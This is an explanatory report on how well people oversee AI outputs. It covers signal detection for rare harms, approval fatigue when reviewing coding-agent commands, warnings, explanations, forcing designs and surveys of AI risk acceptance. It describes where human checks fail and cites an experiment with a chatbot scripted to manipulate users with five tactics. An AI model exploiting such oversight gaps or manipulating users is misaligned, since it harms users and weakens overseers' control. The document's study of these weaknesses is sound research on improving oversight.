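The UK AI Security Institute asks whether developers could get better training signals by pooling several people's ratings, giving more weight to confident raters, or letting raters talk to each other first. Carro and colleagues' results offer some early answers. When they combined individual judgements into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgements. But fewer than three in ten judgements were that confident, so a developer who kept only those would lose most of the data.

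Voting may not work as well on questions where most people share a bias. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris warns that a jury helps when its members make different mistakes but can amplify a mistake they share, as with the 101 raters who preferred the better-written answer.

Checking an AI system's answers online may not help people judge them reliably. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4 and could research it online. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up, which gave them no overall advantage. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This may be because people who have already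 read an answer search for support for it. But everyone saw the model's answer, so we can't tell whether they would have reached better conclusions by researching the question without it.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people with a chatbot outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. They suggest that many participants simply answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the chatbot is right 70% of the time. This strategy gives

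0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.82

or 82% accuracy, without the person judging a single one of the chatbot's answers. As systems improve, there will be fewer questions on which people know better, and the strategy will turn into plain deference. A team's high score therefore doesn't prove that the human member can supervise the AI.

Other questions on the institute's agenda remain open. For instance, raters who take longer may judge better but produce fewer ratings, and nobody knows whether quality or quantity matters more for training. The institute also asks whether people can recognise a trustworthy answer in a field they don't understand, as they sometimes can with human experts.

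### Why rare harms are hard to catch

In each of the debates, one of the two sides was wrong, whereas someone who reviews a system in use mostly sees acceptable outputs, so a larger share of their alarms tends to be false. Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell harmful outputs from harmless ones from their readiness to raise an alarm. It uses the hit rate, which is the share of harmful outputs the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless outputs they flag. We need both because someone who flagged everything would have a perfect hit rate without distinguishing harmful outputs from harmless ones.

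Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, and a reviewer flags 80% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. That makes 8 correct flags and 99 false alarms. Only about 7% of the flags are right, and 2 harmful outputs pass. The same reviewer looks much better or worse when harm is more or less common:

| Harmful outputs per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
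|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 47% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 99.9 | 0.8% |

If each flag takes five minutes to investigate, the 107 flags in the middle row take about nine hours. Reviewers who find that almost all their alarms are false may start to flag less. To see what this costs, we can use the standard measure of how well someone tells the two kinds of output apart:

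*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. A *d′* of 0 means the person is guessing. Our reviewer's *d′* is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. If they become more reluctant to flag outputs and flag only 1% of harmless ones, while their *d′* stays the same, their hit rate falls to about 42%. They seem to be doing better because about 30% of their flags are now correct, but they miss nearly 6 of the 10 harmful outputs.

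A heavy workload can also reduce *d′* itself, because people who hurry or lose concentration become worse at telling the outputs apart. The UK AI Security Institute lists this as a problem for people who audit AI systems, since it is hard to stay attentive when nearly everything is fine.

### Do people read what they approve?

AI agents that write software often ask permission before they run a command. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Its engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

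The 97% approval rate doesn't measure how many people approve without looking, because most commands are safe and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they do read some requests. Some users have stopped approving individual commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that doesn't ask for permission. These figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which explains why the company replaced most permission requests with an automatic check.

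In a more direct test described in the same article, an outside firm had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a practice environment, and at some point replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, close to the 3% of all requests that ordinary users reject. Testers who had seen many requests may also have been those who clicked fastest, so habit may not explain the whole decline.

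The testers had no code of their own to lose, and people may be more careful with real projects. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Anthropic also had a stake in the result. Its automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, but the article gives no false-alarm rate for either the check or the testers, so the two can't be fully compared. If the testers rejected 3% of harmless requests, the rate at which users reject requests in general, their *d′* would have been about 0.8, far below the reviewer's 2.1 in the example above.

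The testers also added little to the automatic check. They caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. They did better on the commands it blocked, rejecting 137 of 937. If people and software tend to miss the same things, a person reviewing what the software has passed will catch less than their overall hit rate suggests.

### What the bail study measured

In its toolkit, Government Communications argues that even experienced professionals struggle to oversee algorithms. It gives the example of judges, saying that 90% of their overrides of algorithmic bail recommendations increased bias. But the paper it cites, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), measured something different.

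Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large American city. The judges decided whether to release defendants before trial, with help from a simple scoring system that recommended release or detention. They overrode its recommendation in 18% of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended detention. The researchers counted how many released defendants missed a court date or were arrested for a new crime, which they called pretrial misconduct.

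Lenient judges usually see more misconduct than strict ones, whatever their skill, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. They couldn't observe how people detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released. But because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, they could estimate this from the results of judges who released nearly everyone.

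By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a 95% interval from about 78% to nearly all of them. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

The 90% is therefore a share of judges, not of overrides. A judge who did worse overall may still have made many good overrides. The figure also measures predictive accuracy, not bias. Angelova and colleagues measured racial fairness separately, by comparing release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm, so it would be false to say that 90% of judges made bias worse.

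The study still supports the toolkit's broader point that a human check can make decisions worse. But 10% of the judges outperformed the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did and had similar experience, though they were less likely to be former police officers. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked, and in a survey they said they put more weight on defendants' mental health and finances, and less on race. Most judges decided from a written report before a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes, so the results may not apply to people who have more time for each case.

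### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The "high-risk" systems for which the EU's AI Act requires human oversight include tools for sifting job applications. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
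- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Sarah's employer made training optional, so it might not meet that requirement.

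Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum share of AI errors that overseers must catch, and it doesn't require anyone to test overseers with planted errors. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since noticing an AI's mistakes did not stop Vicente and Matute's participants from repeating them.

Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

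## Which measures reduce these risks?

Even when a law requires employers to choose competent overseers, those overseers may still miss wrong answers. Designers and employers have tried to help by changing what people know about an output, how they make each decision, what they gain from being right, and how their organisation uses AI. Developers can also change the model, for instance by adding guardrails against cheating, but people still have to catch the errors that remain.

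A measure that makes people reject more wrong answers may also make them reject more right ones. Suppose an AI is right on a share *p* of yes-or-no questions, and a measure lowers acceptance of its wrong answers by *w* percentage points and of its right answers by *r* points. The change in people's accuracy, in points, is then

(1 − *p*)*w* − *pr*

If the AI is right 90% of the time, a measure that cuts acceptance of wrong answers from 80% to 60% and of right answers from 95% to 90% lowers accuracy by 2.5 points. Rejecting more wrong answers adds 2 points (0.1 × 20), but rejecting more right answers removes 4.5 (0.9 × 5). The measure may still be worth having if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

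### Why constant warnings change little

ChatGPT displays the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested this warning in a randomised trial with 186 medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses. They then saw feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their answer. Students changed it 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% with it.

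The paper's title is stronger than this evidence supports. The published interval is so wide that the warning could have roughly halved or doubled the share of changed answers. The researchers also made every case ambiguous, so the trial can't show whether the warning helps people reject wrong advice in particular. The students gave the advice little weight to begin with (0.15 on average, half the usual figure in such experiments), so there was little for a warning to reduce.

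A warning that never changes is unlikely to help much. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 10% of questions. A warning under every answer leaves the chance that any particular answer is wrong at 10%, so users who already know that chatbots make mistakes learn nothing from it. Now suppose a flag appears on 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it marks 60 of the 100 wrong ones and 90 of the 900 right ones. A flagged answer then has a 40% chance of being wrong, compared with about 5% for an unflagged one.

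A constant warning might make people trust AI less in general, which would lead them to reject correct answers too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of these experiments, discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of it but no less influenced by the false claims it had produced.

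### Showing uncertainty about a particular answer

Some systems give a confidence score with each answer or highlight the words the model is least sure of. This can help only if the scores are accurate, so that about 80% of the answers marked "80% sure" are right. Even then, people may not make better decisions. In an experiment cited by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's real accuracy but did not make their decisions more accurate. From a score of 80%, people can tell that about one answer in five is wrong, but not which one. Li and colleagues found that people can also take on an AI's level of confidence.

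The wording of an answer may also matter. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers matched the wording of a model's explanations to its internal confidence, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another experiment, with 400 people, highlighting uncertain words reduced over-reliance in some conditions but generally did not help people use good advice while rejecting bad advice.

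Another option is to tell people where a system tends to fail, for instance that it often misreads handwritten dates. Blanchard and colleagues found this more promising than general warnings because it helped people detect errors in three kinds of task, but they add that there is little evidence so far.

### Warnings at the moment of manipulation

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that monitors a conversation with a chatbot and appears on screen as a cartoon dog. When the program detects manipulation, the dog barks and names the suspected tactic. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use five manipulative tactics, each once per task. For example, the chatbot praised a hotel that had lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative.

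People who saw no warning went along with 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions, compared with 53.7% for people who saw a warning they could dismiss. People who had to write a reply to the warning before continuing went along with 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups. Briefing people about the tactics beforehand did not significantly reduce how often they went along.

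The researchers had predicted that the compulsory reply would work best. The experiment had only about 30 people in each group, so it can't show that requiring a reply made the warning less effective, but it provides no support for requiring one.

Some of the 18-point fall may come from people refusing good advice. In the flattery tests, for instance, the chatbot paid a compliment and then made a suggestion, which could have been sensible. Participants could mark any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% never marked one that was, and those who saw warnings did not report significantly greater awareness afterwards. The warnings may have just made them more inclined to say no. The effect might also fade, because people get used to repeated warnings.

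A warning about a specific item doesn't always work, either. The "Sponsored" labels in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop did not significantly reduce sponsored choices.

### When do explanations help?

Designers often add explanations to an AI's predictions so that people can spot faulty reasoning. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with clinicians who diagnosed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

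A standard model with visual explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with no AI. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and the explanations did not prevent the harm.

Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation from language models. They showed 125 people AI answers to eight difficult exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether the AI was right. Participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. The last column of the table gives *d′*, the measure of how well people tell two kinds of output apart, calculated from the two percentages.

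| What people saw in Palod and colleagues' experiment | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

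Palod and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only showing arguments both for and against helps people tell the difference. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, but it raised acceptance of right ones by 14. The full reasoning left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, and people who saw it could tell right from wrong about as well as those who saw both sides.

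People accepted wrong answers least often when shown arguments for and against, at a rate 7 percentage points lower than when shown the answer alone. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The best kind of explanation also depends on how often the model is right. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, they would judge about 72% of its answers correctly when shown the full reasoning and 66% when shown arguments for and against.

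How helpful people find an explanation is a poor guide to its value. They rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning helpful 57% of the time.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a way to reconcile the mixed results. They argue that people weigh the effort of solving a task, the effort of checking the AI, and the risk of accepting its answer unchecked. Solving a sudoku may take 20 minutes, while checking a completed one takes a minute or two, so checking is worthwhile. If reading an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, people have little reason to read it.

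In five experiments, researchers tested whether explanations reduce people's over-reliance on AI. The 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance on harder mazes, where checking an explanation took much less effort than finding the way out, but made no difference on easy ones. Explanations that were easier to check reduced over-reliance more.

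This may be why explanations helped the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study so little. They probably needed much the same skill to judge the explanation as to make the diagnosis. It also fits an experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones. With a link, people can check a claim without researching it from scratch.

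### Making people think before they accept

Even an easy check doesn't help if people skip it, so cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can accept an AI output. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to complete a checklist or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

In the original experiment with AI advice, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. Some people immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestion with an explanation. Others used one of three forcing designs:

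- They had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- They had to make their own choice first and could then change it.
- They had to wait 30 seconds while the screen said that the AI was processing the image.

People relied less on wrong suggestions with the forcing designs than with explanations alone, though they still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better on their own. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs helped people who enjoy mental effort more than those who don't, so they may be least useful to the people who are least inclined to check suggestions.

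Forcing also takes time. Waiting 30 seconds for each of 100 suggestions would add 50 minutes to a reviewer's day. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the forcing designs also made people follow fewer of the AI's correct suggestions, which could cancel out the benefit if the AI is usually right.

Newer tests with language models have been less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks for which GPT-4o had produced a plan and a draft. Three of the five contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third had to do both, and a control group did neither.

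The researchers counted the flawed drafts that people accepted and the sound ones they rejected. People who looked for assumptions made the fewest errors of each kind, but no forcing design differed significantly from the control group on either. The clearest difference was between two forcing designs. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than those who considered changes to the plan. However, when the researchers adjusted for individual differences and the task, looking for assumptions was linked to less accurate judgements than no forcing. Because the results depend so much on the analysis, we can't say that either exercise works. Participants thought considering changes was the more helpful exercise.

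Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite another case, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *Who Does What* (2026) also mentions evidence that forcing can make automation bias worse, and warns that doctors can tire of alerts.

In a 2026 randomised trial that Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Consilium*, AI improved diagnosis both when it gave the first opinion and when it gave the second. Requiring professionals to record their own opinion first may therefore not always be safest, but it does let an employer see how often the AI changes people's minds and whether the changes are for the better.

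### Rewards and penalties

If people skip checks because checking takes effort, a larger reward for accuracy should make them check more. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiment with 114 people, a higher bonus for correct answers reduced over-reliance. Shaw and Nave's participants also rejected more wrong answers when they received pay and feedback. However, the bonus in Beck and colleagues' study made no meaningful difference, possibly because only the best performers could earn it, so most people had little to gain from an extra check.

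Employers can rarely pay for each correct decision, because they don't know the right answer at the time. Legal liability is a cruder incentive. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Courts have also punished lawyers who filed AI-invented citations. Blanchard and colleagues cite a database that had recorded 1,434 legal cases involving such false material by May 2026. The threat of punishment clearly hasn't been enough to make every lawyer check, but the number doesn't show that penalties fail, because AI use has grown and nobody knows how many cases there would have been without penalties.

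### Does training protect people?

In a trial reported by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious errors planted in them. About 70% of the physicians consulted the chatbot, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

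The training therefore did not fully protect the physicians from the errors. But all of them had taken it, so the trial can't show whether they resisted the errors better than untrained physicians would have.

Research on misinformation has produced more encouraging results. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that showing people manipulative techniques in advance helped them tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. Most of that evidence is about fixed material such as social media posts. A chatbot mixes helpful and manipulative messages while the user is trying to get something done, which may be why the briefings in the experiment with the cartoon dog had no clear effect.

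Government Communications argues that training should go beyond general "may contain nuts" warnings and tell people what to do about a risk in their own job. This is sensible, because someone who knows that an algorithm may be biased still needs a way to check whether a particular score is biased. Government Communications' own training for Assist, the government's AI tool, is mandatory.

### The UK toolkit's five steps

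A hiring manager who has ten minutes to check 200 scores will miss errors however good the training was. Only the organisation can change that. The toolkit sets out five steps for managing such risks, and its writers describe how they followed them for Assist:

1. Set up a working group with varied skills. The group for Assist included behavioural scientists, engineers and specialists in training and human resources.
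2. Look for possible risks before they cause harm. The team interviewed users, read anonymised samples of their prompts and asked how each use could go wrong.
3. Rank the risks by likelihood and severity. The team reduced a list of more than 100 to 33 priorities.
4. Monitor the priorities and try to reduce them. Each team member took charge of one category of risk.
5. Keep reviewing them. The team meets for 45 minutes every fortnight.

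The toolkit also says that people who check AI outputs need relevant expertise, enough time and the authority to object. Experiments provide some support for the first two. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI did best together on tasks where the people were already better than the AI. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists relied more on the AI when they had only ten seconds per image. Neither team varied whether people felt free to challenge the system.

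The steps are good management practice, but there is no published trial of them. Government Communications reports how many risks it listed and how often it meets, but not whether people accepted fewer wrong outputs as a result. A risk register records what might go wrong and who is responsible for it. A team using one may choose a good remedy or a useless one, so each remedy needs its own test.

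An employer that introduces a tool in stages could run such a test cheaply. It could randomly choose which teams get longer checking times or new training first. It could also plant a few known errors in the outputs every team reviews, and remove any that reviewers miss before they cause harm. It could then compare how many wrong outputs each team accepted and how many correct ones it rejected.

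## How can researchers measure which AI risks people will accept?

Every safeguard takes time or money and still misses some errors, so someone has to decide how much risk to tolerate. That decision should depend partly on what the people exposed to the risk would accept. Researchers can ask them directly, but their answers can change greatly with the wording of the question.

### Why direct questions mislead

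When the Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100, about 7% mentioned AI, according to Rethink Priorities (2024). When YouGov let people pick up to three causes from a list, about 17% picked AI. Few people think of AI unprompted, but seeing it on a list reminds some of them. In its own survey, Rethink Priorities asked Americans to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction. The median answer was about 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%.

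How a survey asks for probabilities can affect the answers even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports on a 2022 tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated existential risks. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median estimate was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

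The follow-up changed the format and added the examples, so we can't tell which change mattered more. People asked for a percentage rarely think of writing 0.0001%, which may have raised the first answers, and the examples may have lowered the later ones. Many people probably had no definite estimate in mind before the researchers asked.

Results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was about 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. But the Harvard audience had chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later.

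Knowing exactly how dangerous people think AI is wouldn't tell us what they would give up to make it safer. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) says that researchers have rarely measured the public's preferences about AI rules against the trade-offs involved. Participants in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) rated how acceptable they found the risks of generative AI in legal tasks and explained the trade-off in their own words. These explanations show what people consider, but not how many extra errors they would accept to save $100 in legal fees.

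### Which biases might distort judgements of AI risk?

Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, review about 20 biases that could affect how the public, developers and policymakers judge AI. Nearly all their evidence comes from research on topics other than AI. They suggest experiments to test whether the biases affect people's judgements of AI, but did not run them.

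| Bias | Evidence from other subjects | Possible effect on judgements of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope neglect | People would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000 | A disaster with 100 million deaths may seem little worse than one with 10 million |
| Framing | 72% chose a treatment that would save 200 of 600 people, but 22% chose it when told that 400 would die | Support for a safety measure may depend on whether people hear about lives saved or lost |
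| Normalcy bias | People respond slowly to disaster warnings and evacuation orders | People may assume that AI will change little |
| Illusion of control | Financial traders with a stronger illusion of control performed worse | Developers racing their competitors may test their systems too little |

Scope neglect is a serious problem when putting a price on a catastrophe. The answers about birds imply a value of 4 cents per bird for the smaller number and 0.044 cents for the larger, about 90 times less. If people treat human deaths the same way, researchers could get almost any value per life by changing the size of the disaster in the question.

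Other biases could push estimates in either direction. The availability heuristic is the tendency to judge by whatever comes easily to mind. Someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may overestimate the danger, while someone who can't recall any event that wiped out humanity may underestimate it. We therefore can't tell from a list of biases whether people worry too much or too little about AI, and either side of the debate could use such a list to dismiss the other's views.

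The survey that compared percentages with odds is more direct evidence, because its questions were about AI and their format changed the answers. The evidence about developers is weaker. Competition plausibly makes them overconfident about controlling their systems, but studies of financial traders can't establish that.

### How a discrete choice experiment works

In a discrete choice experiment, researchers describe options that differ in several features and ask people to choose between them. Suppose we want to know how much error people will tolerate in an AI assistant. We first pick the features, or attributes, such as the monthly price and the share of answers that are wrong. We then pick values, or levels, for each attribute, such as $10 and $15 for the price and 1%, 3% and 5% for the error rate. Each participant sees several choice sets, which are groups of options that combine these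 levels, and picks one option from each set.

To analyse the choices, researchers give each option a score, *V*, which is a weighted sum of its features. People don't always choose the option with the highest score, because they get distracted or care about things the researchers left out. The standard logit model allows for this by adding a random amount to each score. The probability that someone chooses option *i* is then

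*P*(*i*) = exp(*V*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*V*ⱼ)

where exp is the exponential function and the sum covers every option in the set.

Say assistant A costs $10 a month and is wrong 5% of the time, while assistant B costs $15 and is wrong 1% of the time. If each dollar has a weight of −0.1 and each percentage point of error a weight of −0.2, the scores are

*V*(A) = −0.1 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = −2.0

*V*(B) = −0.1 × 15 − 0.2 × 1 = −1.7

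and the formula predicts that people will choose B about 57% of the time. Dividing the weight on error by the weight on price gives people's willingness to pay, which is 0.2/0.1, or $2 a month for one percentage point less error. B's four points of extra accuracy are therefore worth $8 but cost only $5. If B cost $18, the scores would be equal and people would choose each assistant half the time.

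Researchers don't know the weights and have to infer them from people's choices. With two options, the formula implies that the difference between their scores equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their shares. Suppose that when two assistants both cost $10, 60% of people choose one with 3% errors over one with 5%. The difference in scores is ln(60/40), or about 0.4. The assistants differ only by two points of error, so each point has a weight of about −0.2. When people choose between A and B, the 57% share implies a difference of about 0.3. Four points of error account for 0.8, so the extra $5 must account for −0.5, or −0.1 per dollar. With many choice sets, a computer searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

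A single set of weights can hide disagreement between people, so researchers sometimes use a mixed logit model, which lets the weights vary from person to person, or sort people into groups with similar weights.

### What patients want from medical AI

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine visiting a clinic about a rash, which an AI system would diagnose from a photograph. Each person made six choices, each between two versions of the visit. The versions varied at random in six features, and the researchers calculated how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a visit, averaged over the other five.

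| Feature of the visit in Bracic and colleagues' experiment | Compared with | Change in choice, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
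| Representative training data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No certification | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +7.8 |

Bracic and colleagues report that better-than-specialist performance mattered nearly three times as much as FDA approval, but this holds only when the baseline is an AI that performs worse than a general practitioner. Moving from specialist level to better than specialist added 7.7 points, less than FDA approval did. A hospital that already has a very accurate system might therefore gain more acceptance from FDA approval than from further accuracy.

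A clinician's presence mattered to patients about as much as replacing a poor AI with one as good as a general practitioner. This shows what reassures patients, but not whether the clinician would catch the AI's mistakes. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, a biased model made clinicians' diagnoses worse.

Every visit cost the same, so researchers can't use the experiment to put a dollar value on any feature. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 discrete choice experiments, some of which included a price. Participants would pay between 8 and 26 US cents for each extra percentage point of diagnostic accuracy. How well the AI worked was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 uses of AI that the experiments covered.

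### Safety or innovation?

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the United States in December 2025. Participants compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and chose one proposal from each pair. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

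People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. This figure understates the preference, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. When the aims differed, people must have chosen safety about 60% of the time.

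The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and not statistically significant in China. It was stronger among people who saw AI as riskier. It was weaker among highly educated, high-income people in managerial or professional jobs, which matters because policymakers and AI developers often belong to that group.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, with its emphasis on innovation, doesn't match what Americans want. The experiment supports the general direction of this conclusion, but participants weren't told how much safer a proposal would make people or how much innovation they would lose. Someone might choose safety in this experiment and still object to a rule that delayed a cancer treatment by five years. To measure that, researchers would have to vary the length of the delay and the size of the risk, as they vary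 dollars and error rates for an assistant.

### Can we trust these choices?

Researchers can test how firm people's preferences are by giving them the same choice twice. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) reports a survey in which 1,789 American adults chose between pairs of values for AI, such as safety and honesty, and saw each pair again in reverse order. Among the 1,649 people kept in the analysis, the two choices matched 79.3% of the time. If people with no firm preference pick at random, half of their choices will match by chance, which implies that people had a firm preference in about 59% of pairs. People also took about nine seconds longer on pairs where they contradicted themselves, which suggests that they were torn and not just careless.

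The choice of levels can also distort the results. Researchers often rank features by how much the score changes between a feature's worst and best levels. For our assistants, going from 5% to 1% errors changes the score by 0.8, while going from $15 to $10 changes it by 0.5, so accuracy looks more important. If we had used prices from $10 to $30, price would have changed the score by 2.0 and looked far more important, even with the same preferences. Zhang and colleagues give a real example, in which the accuracy of a diagnosis ranged from 60% to 100% but the waiting time only from 0 to 30 minutes. The narrow range may have made waiting seem less important than it is.

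A more serious problem is that the choices are hypothetical. People can say they would pay $20 a month for a safer assistant and then download a less safe one for free. None of the experiments in Zhang and colleagues' review compared people's answers with what they later did.

### How to reward truthful answers

Researchers can make people's answers more reliable by attaching consequences to them. Salvi and colleagues did this at a single price by having people in their shop choose between a book and a dollar. Researchers can find the exact price at which someone would change their mind by using the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, which Anthis and colleagues used for bids on an AI tool. In this procedure, people who bid at least as much as a randomly drawn price pay that price rather than their bid.

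Because the bid doesn't set the price, people can't gain by bidding more or less than an item is worth to them. Suppose a tool is worth 30 cents to someone. If they bid 20 and the computer draws a price of 25, they miss a bargain worth 5 cents. If they bid 40 and it draws 35, they pay 5 cents too much. A bid of 30 avoids both mistakes. But the incentive to bid honestly is weak. If prices range evenly from 0 to 50 cents, an honest bidder gains 9 cents on average, and someone who bids 10 cents too high or too low still gains 8. Participants who find the rule confusing may not bother to work out their best bid.

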